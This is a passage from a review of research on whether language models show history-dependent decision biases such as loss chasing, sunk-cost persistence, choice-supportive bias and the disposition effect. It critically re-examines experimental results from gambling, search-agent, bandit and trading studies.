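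Across the six models, a single loss raised the share of the balance that was bet by an average of 58% with free stakes and 10% with fixed stakes. All of the 10% comes from the shrinking balance, since a fixed bet can't change. A shrinking balance has a larger effect when bets are larger. A model that loses $30 of its $100 and then bets $30 again has raised its share from 30% to 43%, which is scored as a relative increase of 43%.

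Counting falls as zero also pushes the score up. A player with a very large balance might toss a coin before every round to choose between betting $10 and $20. The bet would double a quarter of the time, which scores 100%, and the score would otherwise be about zero. This player would average 25% even though wins and losses had no effect on the bets. Lee and colleagues recognise that the share can rise mechanically, and they interpret their measure as exposure to risk after a loss, not purely as escalation. We therefore can't infer from the 58% how much the models chased their losses.

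After a single win, the share of the balance that models bet rose by an average of 28% with free stakes, even though a win increases the balance and so lowers the share if the bet stays the same. Suppose a model with $100 bets $20. If it loses, it has $80, and raising its share by 58% means betting about $25. If it wins, it has $140, and raising its share by 28% means betting about $36. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the models added more dollars to their bets after winning than after losing, which looks more like the house-money effect than loss chasing. The calculation is rough because both averages leave out cases in which the share fell, and because the models differed. Some raised their bets mainly after wins, while others kept playing whatever happened.

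### Choosing a stake once or after every loss

A model with free stakes can choose how much to bet, change the amount after each result, and bet more than a model with fixed stakes. To separate these freedoms, Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B play under four rules. It played 200 games under the second rule and 100 under each of the others.

| Rule | Games with any bet | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Bankrupt |
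|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stake is $70 | 61% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 | 2% |
| The model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 87% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 | 5% |
| The model picks a stake up to $70 every round | 97% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 | 85% |
| The model picks a stake up to $100 every round | 96% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 | 80% |

Letting the model pick its own stake barely changed the bankruptcy rate, and raising the limit to $100 also made little difference. Letting it change its stake after each result raised the rate from 5% to 85%. The model went bankrupt because it kept playing. It always bet again after its first loss, and a player who never leaves a losing game will almost certainly run out of money. Bet size can't explain the increase, because the average stake was lower when the model could revise it.

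This part of the experiment is the closest to decision theory's dynamic-choice problems. When the model must keep its first stake, that choice partly binds its later ones, and it does much better than when it can reconsider. But Llama committed only to the size of its bet and could stop at any time under every rule, whereas people in Heimer and colleagues' experiment committed to limits at which they would stop. Nobody asked Llama beforehand what it would do after a loss, so the experiment doesn't show that it broke a plan.

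It doesn't show history-dependent choice either, because the two rules leave the model with different options after a loss. Suppose Llama has bet $37 and lost. If it has to keep its stake, it can bet another $37 or stop. If it can revise the stake, it can also bet less. An agent that prefers a small bet to stopping, and stopping to a $37 bet, would quit under the first rule and play on under the second, without giving any weight to the money it had lost.

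The average stake of $30.90 suggests that Llama did not simply switch to tiny bets, but an average over 16 rounds doesn't show what it bet just after losing. A better test would keep the balance, options and stated odds the same and change only the history.

Games in which the model never bet also complicate the comparison. Lee and colleagues repeated the test of fixed and revisable stakes on two models. Bankruptcy rose from 6% with fixed stakes to 82% with revisable stakes for Llama, and from 1% to 15% for Gemma 2 9B. But with fixed stakes, Llama placed a bet in only 56 of 100 games and Gemma in only 21. If we count only those games, Llama's fixed-stake bankruptcy rate is 11%, still far below 82%. Gemma's is about 5%, based on a single bankruptcy, and the difference between that and 15% could easily be chance.

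A broader check used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all five additions in the prompt. In one set of games, every bet was fixed at $10, $30, $50 or $70. In the other, the model could bet any amount up to the same limit. Averaged over the three models, letting the model choose its bet led to more bankruptcies, by 7 percentage points at the $10 limit, 37 at $30, 22 at $50 and 45 at $70.

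Part of this difference again comes from games in which the model placed no bet. When the only possible bet was $70, GPT-4o-mini bet in 36% of games, but it bet in all of them when it could choose a smaller amount. Gemini's results are more informative because it played every game under both conditions. It went bankrupt in 20% of games when the bet was fixed at $70 and in 62% when it could choose an amount up to $70. Its average bet was smaller when it could choose, but it played twice as many rounds and staked a total of $282 per game, compared with $188 when the bet was fixed.

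To allow for this, Lee and colleagues compared games at the point where the model had staked the same total. By the time Gemini had staked $200, it had gone bankrupt in 18% of the fixed-stake games and 34% of the free-stake games. Their other comparisons of this kind went in the same direction. However, each group had at most 50 games, and Lee and colleagues chose the totals to compare after running the experiment.

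The result also depends heavily on the additions to the prompt. Without them, neither GPT model went bankrupt in this check, at any limit or with either kind of stake.

### Targets that rise during play

Lee and colleagues' second game comes closer to comparing planned and actual stopping. In each round, the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles that lost money on average. In the version for the open models, the gambles had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of paying 3.6 times, and a 10% chance of paying 9 times, so each lost 10% of the stake on average. Some prompts included an instruction to set a target, and the model saw its previous target in later rounds.

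With this instruction, the models went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% without it. They also chose the riskiest gamble more often. An instruction to maximise the reward did not increase bankruptcies in this way. Some increase in bankruptcies is unsurprising when the model has a target above its starting balance, because the target is a reason to keep playing a game that loses money.

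The models also raised their targets as they played, in 48% to 50% of games with the instruction and 11% to 17% without it. These counts included phrases such as "reach $150" that may not have been real targets. When Lee and colleagues counted only explicitly stated targets, the rates were 25% to 37% with the instruction and close to zero without it.

A model that reaches its target and then sets a higher one continues past the point where it had planned to stop. To check for this, Lee and colleagues counted only target increases made after the balance had reached the current target. These increases were still more frequent with the instruction in all four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompt already stated the odds of each gamble, so the models had not learned anything that would make continuing more attractive.

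This is evidence of dynamic inconsistency, but it is not conclusive. A target may be a hope rather than a firm plan to stop. In the slot-machine game, the instruction to set a target also appeared again before every round, so a model may name a new target only because it was asked to. Rising targets did not always lead to more bankruptcies either. The two open models raised their targets in more than a quarter of games with the instruction, yet their combined bankruptcy rate rose by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. A more direct test would be to run Heimer and colleagues' comparison of binding and non-binding limits on a model.

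### What the models knew and what they wrote

Some slot-machine prompts gave neither the payout nor the chance of winning. Under those prompts, a model has reason to try a few bets because the results are evidence about the machine. The hint about a hidden pattern gives it another reason to examine its wins and losses. In many of the games, therefore, only part of the model's history should affect its choices.

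Prompts that included both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of additions. Bankruptcy fell much more when Lee and colleagues added a statement that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once gives the highest expected value. When models could choose stakes of up to $70, this statement reduced bankruptcy from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to zero for Gemma, but only from 82% to 47% for Llama.

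Copying an example seems to explain little of the difference between fixed and free stakes. Lee and colleagues put a sample game in the prompt, with either cautious or rising bets. The rising bets clearly increased bankruptcy in only one of six pairings of an OpenAI or Google model with a betting rule. In that pairing, Gemini with free stakes, the rate rose from 21% to 52%. An error in the sample games also made the rising bets look more profitable than they were.

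The models often wrote about winning back losses. Lee and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "recover" and "win back". In decisions made after a loss, these phrases were 5 to 18 percentage points more common with free stakes in five of the six models. But the search doesn't show whether a model is for or against the idea. In one quoted answer, GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to bet more to recover its losses, then warns that this could use up its money.

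Their examples of house-money reasoning are less convincing still. In the three answers they quote, the models talk about building a "buffer" or "cushion", but only one of the models was ahead. Another had $80 left of its original $100, and the third had not yet placed a bet. None of the three describes winnings as money it can afford to lose, so the larger bets after wins are better evidence for the effect than these answers.

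### Settled losses and unsettled gains

In Imas's experiment, people bet more after a loss that was still on paper and less after one they had settled in cash. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for the same pattern in 25 models. Each prompt described an earlier gain or loss, either still open or already settled. The model then chose a stake of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs for its next slot-machine session and rated how much risk it wanted on a scale from 1 to 5. The model had not placed the bets in the earlier session itself.

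In an analysis of 53,547 stakes, betting did not follow the human pattern. Larger settled losses led to larger stakes than a small settled loss did, whereas people bet less after a loss is settled. Large unsettled losses raised stakes relative to breaking even, as they do in people, but small unsettled losses lowered them.

Walsh and Barkett compared paper results with breaking even, but settled results with a small settled loss. Because these baselines differ, their main figures don't show whether a model would bet more after a paper loss than after a settled loss of the same size. The figures do suggest that large losses of either kind lead to larger bets, at least on average across many models.

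Paper gains lowered the models' stakes, the opposite of the house-money effect and of the apparent rise after wins in Lee and colleagues' slot-machine task. But both small and large paper gains raised the models' risk ratings. If the models had a stable tendency to gamble more with winnings, their stakes and ratings should have moved together. A house-money effect may therefore depend on whether the model has won the money itself or only read about it, or on how the experimenter asks the question.

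### A smaller balance without the losses

An experimenter can also reduce a model's balance directly, without adding any losses to the transcript. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with poker. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played no-limit Texas Hold'em at tables of six. Each player normally started with 1,000 chips, but in some games one player started with 500 or 100. The models chose each action from a description of the current hand, with no record of earlier hands.

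Having fewer chips made most models more cautious. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Claude and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered noticeably fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering many hands but raised less often with only 100 chips, while Gemini hardly changed. A small balance alone evidently does not make these models gamble desperately, so if they bet more after a run of losses in a similar game, the smaller balance is unlikely to be the reason.

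The comparison with the slot machine is indirect, though. A poker player with few chips can win less from each opponent, so some speculative hands aren't worth playing and caution may be good strategy. These models are also much newer than the six that Lee and colleagues tested.

In another slot-machine study, GPT-4.1 gambled far more with a low balance, but in that condition it was also instructed to take risks. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave the model one of three personas. The rich persona had $10,000 and a goal of preserving wealth, the middle-income persona had $500 and a goal of steady growth, and the poor persona had $50 and a goal of taking "calculated risks" to improve its finances. A winning bet paid twice the stake, and each session lasted up to 50 rounds.

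The personas played an average of 1.1, 7.8 and 37.4 rounds respectively. Dubedy interprets this through prospect theory, arguing that the poor persona accepts risk because it sees itself as already behind. A simpler explanation is that the model followed its instructions. Anyone asked to avoid unnecessary risk should refuse to play a slot machine, and the rich persona nearly always refused. The published counts imply that it placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions. The poor persona seems to have chosen to stop in only about five of its 150 sessions, so most of the others must have ended at the round limit or when the money ran out.

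The goal and the balance changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The differences between personas were present from the first round, so the study doesn't show a response to losing. Giving all three balances the same goal would separate the effect of the balance from that of the goal.

Dubedy also reports that the model hardly revised its beliefs as it played. The clearer evidence of weak learning is the model's fairness ratings, which on a scale from 0 to 100 averaged 60 for a machine that won half the time and 54 for one that won 35% of the time. For the poor persona, the correlation between the round number and the model's estimate of risk was only 0.03, but it could be this low even if the model learned correctly. Its estimates should rise on a bad machine and fall on a good one, and these changes could cancel out when the machines are combined.

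A third machine was the only one on which losing could be a good reason to continue. Its chance of winning started at 40% and rose by 5 percentage points after each loss, up to 80%, so a bet had a positive expected value after three losses in a row. The model rated this machine almost the same as the 35% machine, so it apparently did not account for the rising chance of winning.

### When losses should change the next choice

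In the Iowa Gambling Task, a standard psychological test, players pick cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay less per card but make money overall. Players don't know this at the start, so they have to learn which decks are better from their wins and losses.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 120 people with five models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on a reworded version of the task. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did. According to a formula fitted to the choices, every model except GPT-4o also reacted more strongly to penalties than people did. Learning poorly from losses therefore can't be a general explanation for why some models keep gambling after them.

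Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, used the same task but first had a model imagine and describe an irrelevant scene that would make someone feel, for example, angry. They kept the description in the conversation while the model played. Their main tests used four small open models, with 18 runs for each combination of settings.

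On average, the emotional scenes did not significantly change how the models played. In some combinations of model and agent design, an angry scene made the agent less sensitive to penalties and could also lead it to settle on a few decks too early. Some differences of this kind would appear by chance, because several models, agent designs and versions of the game were tested. If the differences are real, they are a clear case of the irrelevant past affecting choice, because an imagined scene contains no information about the decks.

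Li and colleagues also used the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players can see the odds and don't have to learn them. Players see ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin. They guess the colour of that box and decide how much to stake. The models almost always chose the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the split was six to four.

People adjusted their stakes to the odds better than the models, which changed theirs less. People bet about a quarter of their points when the split was six to four, and much more as it became more uneven. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% at every split, while Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30%.

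Whether 90% is too much depends on the goal. If a correct guess wins the amount staked, betting as much as possible gives the highest expected score whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest scores. But a player who bets 90% at six to four has a 16% chance of guessing wrong twice in a row, which would leave it with 1% of its points. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the player would bet 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one.

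The Kelly criterion is also a useful standard for judging loss chasing. It sets the share of the balance to bet using only the odds and the payout, so a player who follows it bets the same share after a loss, which is fewer dollars because the balance is smaller. On Lee and colleagues' slot machine, the Kelly share is zero.

### Newer models over a football season

Newer models have played a longer game in which the right stake is harder to find. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), agents bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. They could analyse past matches, write prediction programs and decide how much to stake on each game. They had to place at least one bet every match day, even if only a penny. Five models each played the season five times.

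Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with average losses of 8% and 11%, and neither went bankrupt.

Some of these agents responded to losses by betting less. After a series of losses, one Opus 4.6 run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the amount that the Kelly criterion recommended. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that its predictions were no better than the bookmakers' and bet pennies on most of the remaining match days. Betting less was sensible, because losses are evidence that the predictions are poor.

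Other runs look more like problem gambling. In one, GLM-5 more than doubled its money, then lost most of it by betting on underdogs in the last 15 match days. In another, Kimi K2.5 ignored its own staking calculation and bet everything on its final match. These are single cases with no comparison group, so earlier wins or losses may not have influenced either decision. An agent can also bet heavily because its prediction program overestimates its chance of winning.

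The agents often failed to follow their own staking plans. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when placing bets. Some of these agents simply failed to carry out their plan, which differs from reconsidering it, as people do when they move their loss limits. In one Kimi run, the agent wrote a correct staking function but kept producing faulty commands, and then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

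## Earlier answers and failed work placed in the transcript

When a model gambles, a loss also shrinks its balance, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed its next bet. Experimenters can avoid this by keeping the task fixed and varying only the recorded past. They have varied failed searches, earlier answers and repeated choices in this way, and many models tend to continue whatever behavior the transcript shows.

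A model may carry on with a course of action because of a sunk-cost effect, because it is copying the pattern of its earlier turns, or because it infers that the path was worth following. A sunk-cost effect should grow with the effort already spent. Copying should depend on the wording and format of the earlier turns, and inference should depend on what those turns reveal about the task.

### Ten steps down a dead end

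Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) had models answer questions by searching small collections of documents about invented people and organisations. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. A trail of four documents leads from the event to its curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to the correct answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the organising committee to Meridian Analytics and never reaches the answer.

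In one condition, the transcript began with ten planted searches along the dead-end trail, with the results the search tool would have returned. In another, it began with ten searches for unrelated documents in the same collection, matched in format and to within 5% in length. The third condition had no history. In every condition, the agent could then search or open documents a total of 12 times. Xiao and Yu counted the agent as having switched strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

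With no history, every model did this in every collection. Qwen3-Next did so 87% of the time after the neutral steps and 23.5% of the time after the dead-end steps. Its total drop therefore splits into two parts:

100 − 23.5 = (100 − 87) + (87 − 23.5) = 13 + 63.5

Having ten earlier steps of any kind in the transcript accounts for the first 13 points, and the other 63.5 come from those steps having followed the dead end.

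| Model | Switched after neutral steps | Switched after dead-end steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Each model was tested on about 200 questions. The seven models between Qwen and MiniMax dropped by 3.6 to 17.4 points, and all seven drops are statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 is missing because its safety filter blocks fabricated tool histories.

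The measure is crude. An agent that wastes eight of its 12 calls on the dead end and then finds the right trail counts as having switched, so some of the recorded switches could have come after long delays. An agent that gives up or answers early counts as not having switched, even though it put no more work into the dead end. Some of Qwen's failures to switch may be cases like this.

Staying on the trail may have been reasonable, although ten searches without an answer are evidence against it and should make an agent more willing to leave. All ten planted steps were searches, so the agent had not yet opened any of the documents they found. The planted history also ended with an instruction to continue "from where you left off", which a model could fairly read as a request to stay on the same trail.

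The amount of effort seems to matter less than a sunk-cost explanation would suggest, at least for Qwen. Xiao and Yu also planted histories of two and five dead-end steps, and Qwen's switching rate had already fallen a long way after two. Copying may be a better explanation. Gumaan points out that a failed command in the transcript has opposing effects, because it gives the model text to copy but also shows that the command failed. The planted searches gave the models plenty to copy and no error messages, only results that didn't contain the answer.

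### The same work presented as notes

If the dead end held agents back because they felt responsible for it, it should have less effect when described as someone else's work. Xiao and Yu tested this by turning the planted steps into a short list of notes placed before the question. One version described the notes as the agent's own work so far, and the other as the work of a previous assistant.

None of the ten models showed a significant difference, this time including Fable 5. For eight of them, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction. Qwen switched 8 percentage points less often when the work was someone else's, which is the opposite of escalation of commitment, but that difference could be due to chance.

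However, most models had little room to show a difference between the two labels. The confidence intervals for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are as wide as expected if every trial ended the same way under both labels, presumably with a switch. If so, Opus 5 failed to switch in 15% of cases when the dead end appeared as its own tool calls, and in none when the same steps appeared as notes.

That comparison is indirect, but it counts against a sunk-cost effect because both formats record the same amount of wasted work. It fits better with models continuing the pattern of their own turns, or with models following the instruction to continue from where they left off, since the instruction in the notes version was only to continue the investigation.

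Xiao and Yu also had agents reach the dead end through their own searches, with nothing planted in the transcript. They altered the search tool so that the first five searches favoured the wrong trail. Later searches worked normally, and the total limit was still 12 calls.

The results are hard to interpret because many agents answered before making a sixth search. Qwen reached one in only 25 of 200 trials, but switched in 24 of those. Haiku 4.5 reached one in 76 trials and switched in about half. Agents that keep searching may be the ones most willing to try something new, so these rates don't describe the model as a whole. Opus 5 doesn't have this problem because it reached a normal search in all but one trial. It switched in 85% of those, about the same as after ten planted steps. But no version of the experiment made the first five results merely irrelevant, so it is unclear how often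 Opus would have switched without the dead end.

Records of coding agents show similar persistence without any planted history. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), command-line agents typically kept working after an error that left them no way to succeed. Once they had settled on a wrong diagnosis, further repairs rarely helped. But the researchers identified these errors in hindsight. An agent that doesn't know it can no longer succeed has good reason to keep trying, so the records don't show whether the agents persisted because of the effort they had already spent or because they misjudged their chances of success.

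### A first answer, shown or hidden

An earlier answer is shorter and easier to control than a history of ten searches. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. The model answered with a single letter. In the next turn, it saw either its answer or "xx" in its place. It also received advice that agreed or disagreed with its answer, or no advice. The prompt attributed the advice to a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. Gemma then gave a final answer.

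Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The table splits these rates by type of advice. The last two columns show how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the level given by Bayes' rule, on a scale where 1 is certainty.

| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer shown | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
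|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The cases with no advice give the clearest evidence. They added no new information about the city, but showing Gemma its own earlier answer made it overconfident and kept it from ever changing that answer. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias.

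Seeing its earlier answer gave Gemma no new information about the latitude. Gemma had not reasoned before answering, and the software had drawn the answer letter at random according to the model's own probabilities, which the model could compute again from the question. o1-preview may have had more reason to trust its earlier answer, because it reasons before it answers and may not see that reasoning later, so the answer could sum up work no longer in view. It changed its answer 42.6% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and 18.1% of the time when it was shown.

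When the advice disagreed, seeing the first answer brought Gemma's average confidence closer to the ideal, because Gemma gave far too much weight to disagreement. Suppose its confidence in its answer is 75% and an adviser who is right 60% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall only to 67%, so it should keep its answer. With the answer hidden, Gemma usually switched after such advice unless its initial confidence was above about 92%. Even advice with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is worthless in a choice between two options, usually changed Gemma's answer if its initial confidence was below 77%. Removing earlier answers from the transcript would therefore correct one error but expose this overreaction to disagreement.

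The effect of a visible answer also varies between models. With no advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was shown. With contrary advice, the rates were 87.9% and 83.8%, so GPT-4o changed its answer only slightly less often when the earlier one was visible.

To test whether Gemma was merely copying the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it to pick the even number out of two, which it could always do correctly. They sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the visible answer 74.5% of the time when that answer was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was right, so its second answer evidently still depended on the question.

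This rules out blind copying but not a moderate bonus for repeating an earlier answer, like the one in the repetition formula described above. An easy question can't reveal a bias that matters mainly in close decisions, and neither can the sunk-cost stories in which quitting was clearly better.

### Whether it matters whose answer it was

Kumaran and colleagues also told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size, and the effect vanished. Gemma departed from the first answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own.

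The prompt that attributed the answer to another model also described that model's accuracy as "unknown", just before introducing an adviser with a stated accuracy. The prompts about Gemma's own answer contained no such warning. Gemma may have ignored the other model's answer because it seemed unreliable, rather than because it came from another model.

If another model is better than chance, its answer should carry some weight as a second opinion, while Gemma's own earlier letter should carry none. Gemma did the reverse, which good inference alone would not produce. One would expect this pattern from a drive for consistency, or from a model that treats its own repetition as confirmation.

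Ownership made no detectable difference to Xiao and Yu's search agents, possibly because the agents almost always switched, which left little room for a label to show an effect. The content of the history may also explain the result. A model can agree or disagree with its own earlier answer, but a list of searches makes no claim, and the documents are equally useful whoever found them. The experiments also used different models, and Xiao and Yu's labels came with no information about reliability.

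There is separate evidence that labeling an argument as the model's own affects its answers. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read a counterargument to their current answer. Some prompts presented it anonymously, and others said the model had produced it in an earlier session. Attributing the argument to the model increased the rate of changed answers in every model, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The label weakened models' attachment to their current answer by giving the opposing argument more weight. But the study compared this label with anonymity, not with a named rival, so the models may simply have treated themselves as a better source than an unknown one.

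Many models may not recognise their own messages without a label. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports a test in which models had to identify whether they, the user or the system had written the preceding message. Only seven of 25 models met the researchers' standard for recognising their own messages. Changing a written label of who wrote a text may therefore have a different effect from moving the same text from the user's turn to the model's.

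Xiao and Yu's agents also did not generally defend their own guesses once they could look for evidence. In a separate test, the agents had to state a hypothesis before searching. Compared with stating no hypothesis, this changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 percentage points, and the only significant change was an improvement in GLM-5. A wrong guess supplied by the user lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 points. The two effects aren't exactly comparable, because the agents' guesses differed from the user's, and a model asked about invented people has little to base a guess on.

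When models do show attachment to a past choice, training can weaken it. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, studied how models describe options after choosing between them. When attributing good features, GPT-4o-mini favoured the chosen option over the rejected one by 0.32. After training on 2,500 examples, some of which had the model judge the same feature in both chosen and rejected options, it favoured the rejected option by 0.07. The test measured only descriptions, so it doesn't show whether the training would also make a model more likely to change its choice.

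A direct test of ownership would show a model the same first answer, labeled either as its own or as another model's, and state the same accuracy in both cases. If the answer still had more influence when labeled as the model's own, reliability could not be the reason.

### Half-filled nets

The sea-animal game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* is closer to an ordinary sunk-cost problem, because the agent builds up a catch and loses it by switching. Each net holds 33 units of one kind of animal. In each of 300 rounds, the player sees how many crabs, octopuses and fish are on offer and picks one kind. If that kind differs from the one in the net, the net is emptied first.

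The contents of the net are a resource, so it is often right to continue even when another animal is more plentiful. If a net contains 20 units of crab and the offers stay at 3 crab and 6 fish per round, finishing the crab net takes five more rounds, while starting again with fish takes six. With only 10 units of crab, finishing takes eight rounds, so the player should switch.

The researchers scored persistence as the value of switching at which a player was equally likely to stay or switch, so an ideal player would score zero. People averaged 3.17, Qwen3 32B 2.67, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55, so all of them persisted too long. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, averaged −1.68 and gave up too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a net in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those, so the researchers could not calculate its score.

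These numbers measure excess persistence but don't identify its cause. A player might dislike wasting the catch, which would be a sunk-cost effect, but it might also misjudge how long each net will take or assume that a good offer won't last. The prompt also listed every earlier round, so a model that had chosen crab many times in a row may have been copying its earlier choices.

Two comparisons would help. The first would look at the choices models make when a net is empty. Changing animals then loses nothing, so a model that still favours its previous animal over a better offer is showing a habit. The second would give some players 20 units of crab at the start and have others collect them over several rounds. Both groups would have the same resources and offers, but only the players who collected the crab would have worked for it.

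### Repeated choices with nothing invested

In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The choices are free and don't build toward a project, so a tendency to repeat earlier ones can't be a sunk-cost effect in the usual sense.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used planted histories to distinguish copying from learning. They gave Gemma 2 models a record of random presses on ten buttons, with the last press repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time.

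The larger model instead favoured the best button it had found so far and stopped looking for better ones. In games of 50 rounds, it tried only about 65% of the ten buttons. High rewards are a reasonable basis for favouring a button, but sticking with it is not a good strategy when many rounds remain and a third of the buttons are untested.

Both tendencies could explain the rigid behaviour that Wang and colleagues found in their two-planet game, where models kept visiting one planet even though both gave a reward a quarter of the time. In about two thirds of runs, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 stayed on one planet for the rest of the game after an initial warm-up. People in a comparable experiment split their choices almost evenly.

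The results across runs show that early luck mattered. The models almost always visited planet X first. Under one sampling setting, DeepSeek's visits were split evenly between the planets on average, but individual runs were very lopsided. In many runs, the model must therefore have switched to planet Y early and stayed there.

Such a move can be sensible at first. Suppose an agent finds nothing on three visits to X, then finds gold on five of 20 visits to Y. If it started with no idea of the odds, it should now put the chance of gold at 20% on X and 27% on Y. Y is the better bet for the next round, but three visits are very little evidence about X, and with 77 rounds left, X is worth checking again. The models rarely checked. They may have stayed with Y at first because of the evidence and later because they were copying their earlier choices, but a record of natural play can't show when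 the reason changed.

In another version of the game, planet X won 75% of the time and planet Y won 25%. Most models scored close to the 75 wins expected from always choosing X. They also tended to try X first, so their scores may partly reflect that preference rather than learning. Making Y the better planet in half the games would show how much of the score came from learning.

In the main task of *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans'*, players had 144 rounds in which to choose a potion and try to find its recipe. A two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes. Recipes never changed, so a combination that failed once would always fail, and players could infer nothing that would justify trying it again.

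People chose the same potion as in the previous round 54% of the time, compared with 93% for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 mostly repeated a recipe that worked, and got the potion right in 87% of rounds. That is reasonable if the aim is to succeed, although GPT-5 did not learn the other recipes. Claude repeated its choice just as often, even though it succeeded in only 7% of rounds.

Claude's favourite was the first potion on the list in all 50 of its runs. The list kept the same order throughout a run, so a model that always picked the first item would look extremely persistent even if it ignored its history. In the sea-animal game, the order changed every round, so position cannot explain Claude's behaviour there.

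When GPT-5.4 played the potion game through a website like the one people had used, it tended to repeat the same potions and ingredients whether or not they had worked. The ingredients were free, so it had no spending to recover. It may have been copying its earlier actions, or it may have lost track of its failures, since the website, unlike the text version, did not necessarily list every past attempt.

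The researchers also cut the text models' record to as few as the last 12 rounds. This made most models less successful but hardly changed which potions they chose. This kind of repetition evidently doesn't require a long history, although 12 rounds still give the models plenty to copy.

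## Trading agents in simulated and live markets

Trading agents often see the price they paid for each asset they hold. Human investors tend to sell assets that have risen above their purchase price sooner than assets that have fallen below it. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman first described this tendency, called the disposition effect, in 1985.

Language models have shown a small effect of this kind in a simulated market, although the agents may just have been selling overpriced shares. The largest record of agents trading outside the laboratory does not measure the effect.

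### Two shares with the same future

Suppose an agent bought one share of A for $80 and one share of B for $120. Both now trade at $100, and the agent has to sell one because it needs $100. If it has the same expectations for both shares, and taxes and fees are the same, the purchase prices don't affect the outcome: it will have $100 in cash and a share worth $100 either way. An agent that regularly sells A in this position is making a history-dependent choice.

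Prospect theory offers one explanation. Suppose each share is about to rise or fall by $20 with equal probability. The agent measures gains and losses from the purchase price and, as in the earlier example, values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −2√x. Selling A secures a gain of $20, worth 4.5, while keeping it leads to a gain of $40 or nothing, worth 3.2 on average. Selling B locks in a loss of $20, worth −8.9, while keeping it leads to a loss of $40 or nothing, worth −6.3 on average. So the agent sells A and keeps B.

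Taxes and beliefs about prices can change the answer. In many countries a realised loss reduces the investor's tax bill, which is a reason to sell B. An agent that believes prices tend to reverse also has a reason to sell A if A has risen recently. That reason doesn't depend on what the agent paid, so it would apply equally to someone who bought A this morning at $100.

Studies of human brokerage accounts usually measure the disposition effect as the share of gains that investors realise minus the share of losses they realise, as *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) explains. An investor who takes 10 of 50 chances to sell a winner and 5 of 50 chances to sell a loser scores 20% minus 10%, or 10 percentage points. Simply counting sales would not work, because investors have more winners to sell in a rising market.

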